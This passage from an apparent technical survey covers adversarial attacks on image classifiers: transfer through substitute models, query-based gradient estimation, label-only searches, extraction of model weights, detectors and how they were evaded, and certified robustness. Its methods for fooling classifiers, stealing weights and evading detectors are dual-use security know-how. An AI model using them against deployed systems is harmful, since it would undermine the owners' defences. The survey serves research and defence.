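| Amazon | Neural network | 100 from MNIST | 2,000 | 95.68% |
| Google | Logistic regression | 100 from MNIST | 800 | 88.94% |
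| Google | Logistic regression | 100 from MNIST | 2,000 | 97.72% |

The figure of 9,600 follows from the doubling rule, and the 2,000-query attacks used the slower growth.

These percentages include images that the models would have misclassified anyway, about 5% for MetaMind and 8% for the other two. The changes were also large. By comparison, Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack needed an average L∞ distance of only 0.16 to reach a random target on their undefended MNIST network. According to Amazon's documentation, its model was a logistic regression, which probably explains why a substitute of the same type did so well with 800 queries.

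A substitute can be a poor classifier and still produce adversarial examples that fool the target. The one that started from trackpad drawings classified only 67% of MNIST test images correctly, yet most of its adversarial examples fooled MetaMind's model. On a traffic-sign dataset, examples from a substitute with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from two substitutes with 71%.

Papernot and colleagues tested the saliency attack, JSMA, only on an MNIST network of their own, not on any of the hosted models. They had it change a fixed number of pixels, even if the substitute's label changed sooner. When the attack raised 56 pixels by 1, an average of 14.70% of the altered images fooled the target, compared with 55.53% at 224 pixels. Successful white-box attacks in the 2015 experiments had changed only about 32 pixels on average.

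Papernot and colleagues concluded that JSMA and the fast gradient sign attack transfer about equally well when the average change per pixel is the same. But to match a fast gradient sign attack with ε = 0.4, JSMA has to raise 40% of the pixels (about 314) by 1, which is not a small L0 distance.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

The fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the gradient, so it makes the same change for any two networks whose gradients have the same signs. Partial agreement is often enough. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example had n = 784 features with an average weight of m = 0.1, and moving each feature by ε = 0.1 shifted the score by 7.84. If the attacker uses a substitute that has the correct sign for only a share a of the features, regardless of how large their weights are, the shift becomes

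εmn(2a − 1)

This is 1.57 if 60% of the signs agree and 0 if half agree. An attack on a few pixels benefits less from this averaging because it depends on individual pixels, and those that matter most to the substitute may matter little to the target.

Papernot and colleagues compared the gradient signs of nine substitutes with those of the target on MNIST images. They used a chi-square test, which gives a score of about 729 if the signs are independent. Random signs scored 596, while the substitutes scored between 61,403 and 88,813, so their gradients were clearly related to the target's. But the score didn't predict how well adversarial examples transferred. The substitute with the lowest score had the best transfer rate, 75.74%, while the one with the highest score reached 61.17%. Counting matching signs was more informative, because substitutes with poor transfer had fewer pixels whose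 signs usually agreed with the target's.

Targeted attacks transfer less easily than untargeted ones, because both models must assign the altered image to the same wrong class. A change that lowers the correct digit's score on both networks might lead the substitute to output a 7 and the target an 8. As ε increased, MetaMind's model labelled most of the altered images 4 or 8, and at ε = 0.25 it classified 89% of the altered 3s as 8s. These attacks were untargeted, but an attacker who wanted a 7 would seldom have got one from such changes. Carlini and Wagner improved transfer by increasing the substitute's confidence in the wrong class, which requires a larger change to the image.

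Defences affect transfer in different ways. Papernot and colleagues overcame defensive distillation by using a substitute model, which was not distilled and so had usable gradients. They used the same method to attack adversarially trained networks.

| ε in training | ε in the attack | Success of the white-box attack | Success through a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
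| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

In the first two rows, the black-box attack succeeds far more often than the white-box attack, which is a sign of gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues concluded from the third row that training with larger changes prevents the black-box attack. But they tested only the one-step attack that the network had trained against, so a stronger attack might have succeeded more often.

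### Estimating derivatives from scores

If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can measure its derivatives without a substitute. The simplest method is to raise one feature by a small amount h, query the model again and divide the change in the output by h:

∂F/∂xᵢ ≈ (F(x + heᵢ) − F(x)) / h

where eᵢ is 1 for feature i and 0 for all the others. In the two-input network, raising x₂ from 0.5 to 0.6 gives an estimate of 0.44 for class 2, close to the true derivative of 0.43. A smaller h is more accurate in principle, but if the service rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, a step of 0.01 produces no visible change.

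JSMA-F, the version of JSMA that uses probabilities, needs only the derivatives of the target class's probability, so an attacker could run it using queries. Ranking the pixels of an MNIST image takes 785 queries, one for the current image and one for each pixel. A full attack of 56 steps would take up to 43,960 queries. On ImageNet, each ranking would take about 150,000.

Random directions can reduce the cost. The attacker picks a vector u whose entries are each 1 or −1 at random and calculates

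u × (F(x + hu) − F(x − hu)) / 2h

The estimate for each feature is that feature's derivative plus the derivatives of all the others with random signs. These extra terms make the estimate very noisy until the attacker averages over many random vectors, which cancels them out. Each vector takes two queries, however many features there are.

Other attacks use the scores without estimating derivatives. Sparse-RS, for example, changes random pixels and keeps the changes that help. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) also describes OnePixel, which uses differential evolution to choose a single pixel to change. Differential evolution repeatedly combines the best candidates found so far. These attacks work even when the model has no useful gradient.

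### Searching with labels alone

An attacker can find a point on the decision boundary by binary search when a model returns only labels, even though most small changes to an image leave its label unchanged and so don't show which way to move. Starting with two images that have different labels, the attacker queries the image halfway between them, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Ten queries narrow the point's position to about a thousandth of the original distance.

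An attacker can use the decision boundary to compare how strongly the features affect the output. In the two-input network, the classes meet where 3x₁ = 2x₂, for example at (0.4, 0.6). If the attacker raises x₁ by 0.1, binary search shows that x₂ has to rise by 0.15 to get back to the boundary. The gap between the logits must therefore change 1.5 times as fast with x₁ as with x₂, and in the opposite direction, which matches the actual gap of 3x₁ − 2x₂. For an MNIST image, repeating the search for all the other pixels at ten queries each would take about 7,800 queries.

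Attacks that aim to change few pixels often start with an image that is already misclassified and move it back towards the original. Song and colleagues describe two such attacks. Pointwise restores pixels to their original values one at a time, as long as the image stays misclassified. SparseEvo uses an evolutionary search to improve a list of which pixels have changed.

Song and colleagues adapted both to semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image, and compared them with their own attack, SegPAR. SegPAR treats each kind of object separately so that it does not use all its queries on one easy region. It also counts only pixels whose labels differ from the model's original prediction, whereas RFPAR, the attack it builds on, rewards any change of label, even a switch back to the original.

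The table gives the mean intersection over union for two models on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. For each class, this measure divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area they cover, then averages over the classes. A perfect model scores 1.

| Attack | DeepLabv3: score | DeepLabv3: pixels changed | SETR: score | SETR: pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
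| None | 0.798 | 0% | 0.780 | 0% |
| Pointwise | 0.433 | 5.72% | 0.607 | 9.14% |
| SparseEvo | 0.228 | 5.43% | 0.602 | 5.71% |
| RFPAR | 0.176 | 4.51% | 0.527 | 4.53% |
| SegPAR | 0.101 | 3.33% | 0.481 | 3.89% |

Each attack used between 940 and 1,000 queries per image on average. SegPAR left DeepLabv3's predictions almost useless, while SETR kept more than half its score. A segmentation model gives the attacker a label for every pixel with each query, so these query counts are a poor guide to attacks on a classifier that returns a single label.

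### Recovering weights from raw outputs

With enough queries, an attacker may be able to reconstruct the weights and then run any white-box attack. This is easy for logistic regression if the model returns accurate probabilities. The attacker queries a blank image, then 784 images that each have a different pixel set to 1. From the changes in the log probabilities, the attacker can calculate every difference between the classes' weights, and the predictions depend only on those differences. This takes 785 queries, slightly fewer than Papernot and colleagues needed to train their substitute for Amazon's model. They thought that recovering exact parameters would be difficult to scale to deep networks.

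In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) extracted the parameters of small ReLU networks through queries. Such a network is piecewise linear. The slope of its output changes suddenly at critical points, where a unit switches on or off, and the size of the change depends on that unit's weights.

The network f = 3 max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) has one unit, which is about to switch on at (0.25, 0.5), where the output is 0. The attacker moves 0.1 in each direction from this point and adds the two outputs.

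| Direction of the move | Output after moving forwards | Output after moving backwards | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| x₁ and x₂ together | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The first two sums show that the weight on x₁ is twice as large in magnitude as the weight on x₂. If the weights had the same sign, the third sum would be 0.9, so they have opposite signs. The attacker now knows the unit's signature, which is its weights up to a common factor. The sign of that factor is still unknown, because a unit that switches on in the opposite direction would give the same sums. After recovering a whole layer, the attacker can calculate its outputs and repeat the procedure on the next layer.

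Carlini and colleagues recovered a network with 128 hidden units and 100,480 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 3 × 10⁻⁸. They assumed the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any list of numbers as input, and receives the raw output in 64-bit precision.

Finding the signs was the slow part because their method could require trying every combination in a layer. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) introduced a much faster method and applied it to a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters. But that experiment assumed the signatures were already known. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reported that the existing way of finding signatures failed in practice after about the third layer. Its own attack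 recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers, but with only eight units in each.

### Recovering weights from labels

An attacker who sees only labels can still trace the decision boundary, though not measure the slope of the output. The boundary is flat wherever the network is linear and usually bends where a unit switches on or off. The attacker can use these bends to find some of the critical points and recover weights from them.

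*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, published in 2024, described the first such attack. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues report that it took exponential time and had worked only on networks with up to four hidden units. They developed a polynomial-time method and tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with 935,370 parameters. But the test was not a full black-box attack. They used the network's real weights to calculate gradients, assumed that earlier layers had been recovered perfectly, and left out the time needed to work out which bends belonged to the same unit.

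Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, also found that some units are almost always on, and that in deeper layers the number of queries needed to see one switch off can grow exponentially. They showed how to recover the effect of these units from the next layer instead.

The same three researchers carried out the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026). In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), Chen, Tang and colleagues recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5 in 12.65 hours. LeNet-5 is related to the network used in the 2015 JSMA experiments. The table compares the resources each attack required.

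| Model's answers | Network | Part recovered | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | One hidden layer of 128 units | All | 3 million |
| Labels | LeNet-5 | Convolutional layers | 2.1 billion |
| Labels | Four hidden layers of 16 units | All units except those almost never on | 5.3 billion |
| Labels | Six hidden layers of 16 units | All units except those almost never on | 106 billion |

The last two networks have only about 14,000 parameters each. At 1,000 queries a second, the attacks on them would take two months and more than three years, respectively. The copies gave the same label as the originals on at least 98.4% of inputs, but Ito and colleagues measured this on random noise rather than on images of digits.

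Two networks can give the same labels but have different logits, so JSMA-Z may choose different pixels on a copy than on the original. An adversarial example found on the copy will still work on the original if both networks give it the same label.

Some assumptions behind these attacks are becoming less restrictive. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, showed that the attacker does not need to know a convolutional network's architecture in advance. They inferred the architecture from the pattern of zeros and repeated values in the recovered weights, and got it exactly right for every network they tested.

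The label-only attacks rely on binary searches much finer than the 1/255 steps between pixel values in an ordinary image file, so a service that accepts only such files would block them in their present form. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) adds that the polynomial-time attacks typically need models that calculate in 64-bit precision, so they do not apply to the larger 16-bit convolutional networks it studies.

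## Grey-box access: attackers with partial knowledge

A grey-box attacker knows only part of a model, and researchers disagree about which part is missing. The term can describe an attacker who knows

- the network's structure but not its weights,
- the training data, or similar data, but not the network, or
- the whole network but not the defence around it.

NIST's grey-box category also includes an attacker who has the weights but not the training data. That attacker can run JSMA directly on the network, while one who has only the structure or the data must first train a substitute.

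### Listing what the attacker knows

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, describe the attacker's knowledge with four separate entries:

θ = (D, X, f, w)

D is the training data, X the set of features, f the learning algorithm (including the objective it minimises) and w the trained parameters. A hat over an entry means that the attacker knows it only partially or has only an estimate of it.

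| Attacker | Knowledge | Biggio and Roli's term |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everything | (D, X, f, w) | White-box |
| Collects similar data and trains the same kind of model | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | Grey-box, surrogate data |
| Also has to guess the kind of model | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | Grey-box, surrogate learner |
| Has only a rough idea of each entry | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | Black-box |

Even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that its developers trained it on pictures of animals. Someone disguising malware has to know whether the detector examines a program's code or its behaviour, because adding code that never runs cannot affect a detector that only watches behaviour.

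Three experiments show how loosely researchers use the labels. Papernot and colleagues attacked MetaMind's hosted digit classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked detectors without having the detectors' weights. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) attacked a network without accounting for a step that altered each image before classification.

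| Experiment | Data | Features | Algorithm | Weights | Researchers' own term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind's classifier | Similar images | Known | Guessed | Estimated | Black-box |
| Carlini and Wagner | Similar images | Known | Known | Estimated for the detector | Limited-knowledge or black-box |
| Guo and colleagues | Not specified | Known | Known, except the transformation | Known | Grey-box |

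In Biggio and Roli's notation, the attack on MetaMind is a grey-box attack with a surrogate learner, because the attacker knows that the features are pixels. Carlini and Wagner's attack is a grey-box attack with surrogate data. Guo and colleagues' experiment is harder to classify because the notation has no entry for a defence, so the transformation could count as part of the features or the algorithm.

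The term "zero-knowledge" is also ambiguous. Biggio and Roli use it for black-box attackers, while Carlini and Wagner use it for an attacker who has the classifier's weights but does not know that a detector is present. Athalye and colleagues avoid redefining the terms again and instead list what a defender might reveal or hide: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data, any random choices made at test time, and access to queries. Researchers who specify which of these the attacker knows or can access do not need a label such as "grey-box".

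### Hiding an image transformation

Guo and colleagues tried five ways of removing adversarial changes from ImageNet photographs:

- Cropping: classify 30 random crops of the image and average the predictions.
- Bit-depth reduction: store each colour value with only 3 bits.
- JPEG compression.
- Total variance minimisation: keep a random half of the pixels and build the smoothest image that roughly agrees with them.
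- Quilting: rebuild the image from 5 × 5 patches, choosing similar ones from a collection of a million patches of unaltered photographs.

The size of a change was its L2 norm divided by the L2 norm of the image. With the transformations added, an ordinary network correctly classified 40% to 60% of adversarial images using cropping, and 30% to 40% using total variance minimisation or quilting. The same network classified 76% of unaltered images correctly.

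They then trained networks on transformed images and attacked those networks directly, still leaving the transformation out of the attack. The table gives accuracy for changes averaging 0.06, or 6% of the image's norm. DeepFool repeatedly moves an image towards the nearest class boundary, treating the network as linear at each step.

| Attack | Cropping | Total variance minimisation | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|
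| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% |
| Fast gradient sign, repeated | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% |

Guo and colleagues criticise other defences for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, and say that their own should work even when the attacker has information about it. But the attacker in their experiments had no information about the transformation, a setting they once call "white-box". They argue that the best transformations would still be hard to attack because they are random and lack a usable gradient, but leave attacks designed for these transformations to future work.

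Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy of these defences to 0%, from more than 60% against attackers who ignored the transformation. To defeat cropping, they only had to average the gradient over random crops. For JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, they calculated the gradient as if the transformation had changed nothing, as they did with PixelDefend. Total variance minimisation and quilting required both methods. The changes were only 0.01, the smallest size Guo and colleagues had considered, and every image received the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

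Secrecy also distorts comparisons between defences. Guo and colleagues combined three transformations and measured 51.5% accuracy under DeepFool, compared with 1.8% for a network trained on adversarial examples from several other networks. The attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained network but not about the transformations. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this favoured the transformations, but the percentages alone don't show it.

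After corresponding with the developers of the quilting defence, Athalye and colleagues note that it may be stronger if the attacker lacks complete information about the quilting process, but they give no measurements for that case. A defender could perhaps keep the patch collection secret and draw new patches after a leak, but an attacker might do nearly as well with patches from other photographs.

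### Detecting adversarial examples

A defender can also try to reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Papernot and colleagues suggested this in 2015 after noticing that neighbouring pixels differed more in digits altered by JSMA than in unaltered ones.

Suppose a detector adds up the squared differences between all pairs of horizontally or vertically neighbouring pixels. A single white pixel on a black background differs by 1 from each of its four neighbours, so it raises the total by 4. Thirty scattered pixels raise it by 120. But a pixel that fills a corner between two strokes removes two differences and creates two others, which leaves the total unchanged. An attacker who knew about the detector could restrict JSMA to pixels like these. The attack would probably have to change more pixels, but it would not raise the detector's total.

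Carlini and Wagner tested ten published detectors against three kinds of attacker. All three know the classifier or can train a similar one:

- The zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector, but has neither its weights nor the exact training data.
- The perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's weights.

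Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers believed, even against the zero-knowledge attacker. The developers had often tested them only on weak attacks. One detector caught 99% of the examples made with JSMA or the fast gradient sign method. Against Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of unaltered images.

With perfect knowledge, they evaded all ten. For detectors that are separate networks, they merged the detector and the classifier into one network with an extra class, "adversarial", whose score is

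(Z_D + 1) × (largest class score)

where Z_D is the detector's score, positive when it judges the image adversarial. If the largest class score is 8 and Z_D is 0.5, the extra class scores 12 and wins. If Z_D is −0.5, it scores 4 and loses. An ordinary targeted attack on the merged network therefore has to fool the classifier and the detector together.

The most effective detector ran the network repeatedly with dropout, which switches off random units, and rejected images whose predictions varied too much. Attacking a merged score failed here because the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner then looked for image changes that would produce the target label in many versions of the network at once, each with different random units switched off, and succeeded 98% of the time.

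One experiment represented limited knowledge by splitting the training data in half, training a network on each half, and using the first network to attack the second. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time without access to the second network's weights.

| Network | Weights known | Weights secret |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 2.05 | 5.1 |
| Trained with an extra "adversarial" class | 2.26 | 5.3 |
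| Dropout detector | 3.68 | 4.23 |

When the undefended network's weights were hidden, the change needed for an attack was two and a half times as large, rising from 2.05 to 5.1 in L2 distance. That is roughly the difference between switching 4 pixels from black to white and switching 26. Adding the extra class made the necessary change only 10% larger.

The figure of 5.1 may overstate the value of secrecy. The attack on the dropout detector needed only 4.23 with secret weights, even though it also had to evade a detector. It searched for changes that fool many versions of a network, which also helps those changes transfer. A similar attack might have needed less than 5.1 on the undefended network. None of these attackers queried the target.

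Another detector rejected images whose features in the network's last hidden layer were far from those of the training images. Keeping its exact details secret made no difference, because an attacker who built a copy from a separate 5% of the training data evaded the original with changes no larger than if they had known it exactly.

### A detector for batches of images

In 2026 researchers were still reporting strong results against attackers who ignore the detector. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a batch of images together instead of judging each one separately. It compares the batch's features from the classifier's next-to-last layer with those of a reference set of unaltered images.

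One of their two measures is the spread of the features. For a set of images,

V = 1 − average similarity between two different images

where the similarity is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the average similarity is 0.7 in the reference set and 0.5 in the batch, the two spreads are 0.3 and 0.5, and the measure is their squared difference, 0.04. The other measure adds random noise to each image and compares how the features respond. To decide whether the combined result is unusual, the detector shuffles the two sets together many times and recalculates it. It flags the batch if the real result exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, which limits false alarms to about 5%.

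Zhou and colleagues report near-perfect detection of examples made with sPGD, even when the attack changed only 10 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. But they describe no sparse attack designed to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner would call the attacker in this test zero-knowledge, and Guo and colleagues would call it grey-box. The result does not show how well the detector would perform against an attacker who knew about it and could change 10 pixels.

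Zhou and colleagues did test attackers who knew the detector, but only with changes spread over the whole image. One attack raised the classifier's loss while lowering the measure the detector uses, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. The detector still flagged 81.8% of batches of 10 images and all batches of 30. It flagged only 44.8% of batches of 50 from a version of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. Zhou and colleagues fixed the weights on that attack's objectives in advance, so a better-tuned attack might have evaded detection more often.

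An attacker who knows only that the detector examines batches can also hide adversarial images among ordinary ones. Zhou and colleagues measured this with dense attacks and 100 reference images.

| Share of adversarial images | Batches of 50 flagged | Batches of 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 11.1% |

When 2% of the images in a batch of 50 are adversarial, the detector flags the batch no more often than its false-alarm rate. Zhou and colleagues show that detecting an adversarial share half as large requires about four times the effective sample size, nm/(n + m), where n is the number of reference images and m is the batch size. Larger batches have limited benefit because the effective sample size always stays below n. With n = 100, it is 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000.

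### How much a secret is worth

Carlini and Wagner's procedure suggests using grey-box tests when an attacker unaware of the defence fails but a fully informed one succeeds. The difference between the results then shows how much secrecy contributes. If the unaware attacker already succeeds, secrecy adds no protection worth measuring, and if a strong attack with full knowledge fails, the defence does not depend on secrecy.

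Defenders who keep their weights private can reasonably cite such a result, because an attacker who must change an image two and a half times as much may make the change noticeable to an inspector. Testing only against attackers with full knowledge would not show that benefit.

The usual objection to a grey-box result is that it holds only while the secret is kept, and how serious this is depends on the secret. Guo and colleagues' attacker knew everything except which transformation the defender used. Anyone who reads their paper has five candidates and could look for a change to the input that works against all of them. Once the attacker guesses correctly, the accuracy above 60% no longer measures the danger, and the defender must invent another defence to have a secret again.

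Weights are easier to replace. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge experiment closely resembles the situation after a leak, when the defender trains a new network and the attacker still has the old one. On the undefended MNIST network, retraining would raise the necessary change from 2.05 back to about 5.1, but the attacker would still succeed 98% of the time.

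## What can be proved about robustness to a few changed features

Papernot and colleagues based the "limitations" in the title of their 2015 JSMA paper on experiments, not a theorem. They fooled one digit-recognition network in nearly all of their attempts. Each success proves that this network is vulnerable on that image, but the experiments cannot show whether every possible network is vulnerable.

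Researchers have since proved two kinds of results. A certificate guarantees that no change to r features can alter one model's prediction on one input. An inevitability theorem shows that, for certain kinds of data, every classifier has errors or adversarial examples close to most inputs. Both concern whether adversarial examples exist, so neither depends on what the attacker knows.

### Voting on random subsets of pixels

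Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, turned an ordinary network into a voting model that comes with a certificate:

1. Choose k of the image's d pixels at random and hide the rest.
2. Ask a network, trained on such images, to classify what remains.
3. Repeat with many random choices, and return the class with the most votes.

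Here k is the number of pixels kept, not the attacker's budget. The network has to distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one, so the input encodes each grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a hidden pixel as (0, 0).

The certificate rests on a counting argument. If a random selection leaves out every pixel the attacker changed, the network receives the same input as before the attack, so its vote stays the same. Suppose an image has five pixels and each selection keeps two. There are ten possible pairs, and each pixel belongs to four of them. An attacker who changes one pixel can therefore alter at most four of the ten votes, whatever the pixel's new value and however the network works.

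In general, changing r pixels affects at most a share

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)

of the votes, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from d. For an MNIST image with d = 784, k = 45 and r = 8, this share is 0.38. A class with more than 0.88 of the votes keeps more than half of them after any change to eight pixels, so the answer cannot change. Even a unanimous vote certifies at most 11 pixels at this setting, because Δ passes 0.5 at the twelfth.

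Keeping fewer pixels makes each vote harder to attack but less accurate. The table shows this trade-off on MNIST. The median certificate is the largest number of changed pixels that the method can certify for at least half the test images, with misclassified images counted as failures.

| Pixels kept | Votes that 8 changed pixels can affect | Accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 32.3% | none |
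| 20 | 19% | 90.3% | 3 pixels |
| 45 | 38% | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| 100 | 67% | 98.8% | 4 pixels |

Counting the votes of every possible subset is infeasible, so Levine and Feizi estimated the leading class's share from 10,000 random subsets. Their certificates therefore hold with 95% confidence.

The loss of accuracy was small on MNIST but large on photographs. The ImageNet figures for the voting model come from 400 images.

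| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Accuracy of the voting model | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 pixels |

Hiding pixels worked better than replacing them with random values, a scheme that Lee and colleagues had independently proposed. Their median certificates were 4 pixels on MNIST and a single colour value on ImageNet. Levine and Feizi argue that random replacement does worse because the network cannot distinguish the replaced pixels from the genuine ones.

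They also attacked their own MNIST model with Pointwise, the attack that restores changed pixels one at a time. It needed a median of 31 pixels on 275 images, compared with 9 for an ordinary network. Since certificates give a lower bound on robustness and attacks give an upper bound, the true median probably lies between 8 and 31.

### Larger certificates and exact verification

Random subsets overlap, so one changed pixel can affect many votes. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) avoids this by dividing the features among separate models, so that a changed feature affects at most one vote. The prediction is then certified against a number of changed features equal to half the lead, rounded down. Suppose 60 models vote on a digit, with 43 votes for "3", 14 for "8" and 3 for other digits. The lead is 29, so the certificate covers 14 changed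 pixels. An attacker who changes 14 pixels can at best move 14 votes from "3" to "8", which leaves "3" ahead by 29 to 28.

Their median certificates were 12 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, compared with 10 on both datasets for an improved analysis of random ablation. These certificates hold with certainty because they involve no sampling. They also hold if the attacker tampers with the same features in the training data, since changing a feature cannot affect a model trained without it.

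Both methods certify models built for the purpose. Proving the same thing about an ordinary network is much harder, as the NP-completeness of finding the smallest change suggests. One way is to let a chosen set of pixels take any values and calculate limits on each unit's output, layer by layer. If these limits show that the correct class always scores highest, no change to those pixels can alter the label. Checking every group of three pixels separately would take 80 million such calculations for one MNIST image. CoVerD, an exact verifier, instead checks larger sets that together contain every group, and splits a set whenever the proof fails.

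Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, made CoVerD faster by using the fact that only t pixels in a set can change at once. To bound a weighted sum of the inputs, they add only the t largest possible effects rather than all of them. The same calculation finds the best t features to change in a linear model. In their worked example, the old method gives a lower bound of −1 on an output, while the new one gives 0.05, which proves that the output cannot be negative.

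The change made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on its hardest problems. The next table covers the first 100 test images of each dataset, with a budget of one pixel. Its third column comes from an earlier exact verifier. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale images of clothing.

| Network | Classified correctly | Robust to every one-pixel change | Proved by the new limits without splitting |
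|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, adversarially trained | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional, adversarially trained | 86 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, adversarially trained | 70 | 61 | 0 |

Most of these images were safe from one-pixel attacks, but for three of the four networks a single pass could not prove it for any image. With splitting, the verifier gives an exact answer if it has enough time. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen allowed up to five hours per image on eight graphics processors to check attacks that change only a few pixels. Voting models take far less computation to certify against attacks that change more pixels, but their certificates do not apply to the network a developer already has.

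Masking also works for text. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) certifies models against attackers who can change some text tokens and also perturb a continuous input. If the defender masks each token independently with probability β, the chance that all r changed tokens are masked is βʳ. The worst case depends only on how many tokens the attacker changes, so the defender doesn't have to search through possible replacements. With β = 0.9 and three changed tokens, at most about 27% of the votes can change.

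### Why errors can lie close to most inputs

Inevitability theorems use a property of high-dimensional data called concentration of measure. A quantity that depends on many independent features, each with a small influence, is rarely far from its average. For instance, the number of heads in 784 coin tosses is usually close to 392.

Suppose that an input has n independent features and that a classifier errs on a share a of inputs. Let D(x) be the smallest number of features that somebody must change to turn x into an input that the classifier gets wrong, and let m be the average of D. Changing one feature changes D by at most 1. For any such quantity, McDiarmid's inequality states that

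share of inputs with D ≤ m − s is at most exp(−2s²/n),

and the same limit applies to inputs with D ≥ m + s. Two steps then give the result:

1. Inputs that the classifier already gets wrong have D = 0, which is m below the average. Their share is a, so a ≤ exp(−2m²/n), and therefore m ≤ √(n ln(1/a)/2).
2. Setting s = √(n ln(1/b)/2) makes the limit equal to b, so at most a share b of inputs have D ≥ m + s.

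All but a share b of inputs therefore lie within

√(n ln(1/a)/2) + √(n ln(1/b)/2)

feature changes of an error. The table sets both a and b to 0.01, which describes a classifier with 99% accuracy and covers 99% of inputs.

| Number of features | Same size as | Changes that reach an error | Share of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | MNIST | 85 | 10.8% |
| 3,072 | CIFAR-10 | 168 | 5.5% |
| 150,528 | ImageNet | 1,177 | 0.8% |

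The number of changes grows only with the square root of the number of features, so the share of features changed shrinks as inputs get larger. With 784 features, cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the number of changes only from 85 to 116. This limit applies to every classifier that makes any errors.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves a general version for any data that concentrates in this way. The argument also has two stages. The first set of changes brings at least half of all inputs within reach of an error, and the second extends this to nearly all inputs. The theorem proves only that these nearby errors exist. When the features are independent, an efficient attack can also find them, and *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extends that result to error rates that shrink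 as fast as one over a power of n.

These distances are much larger than real attacks need. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack fooled an ordinary MNIST network by changing 8.5 pixels on average for the easiest target. So even if a digit's pixels were independent, the theorem would allow a network about ten times as robust, and it cannot explain why existing networks are so fragile.

### A limit for classifiers that make no errors

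Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a limit that applies even to a perfect classifier. It replaces the error rate with an assumption about how widely each class is spread. Let U be the highest density of a class anywhere in the space of possible images, measured so that a class spread evenly over the whole space has U = 1. Consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of that space, as must be true of every class except perhaps one. A random image from the class is then either misclassified or within r pixel changes of another label, with probability at least

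1 − 2U exp(−r²/n).

The proof starts from the fact that images with other labels fill at least half the space. By concentration of measure, all but a fraction 2 exp(−r²/n) of the space lies within r changes of those images. Safe images must lie in the remainder. For a class with peak density U, the probability that an image falls there is at most U times the remainder's volume.

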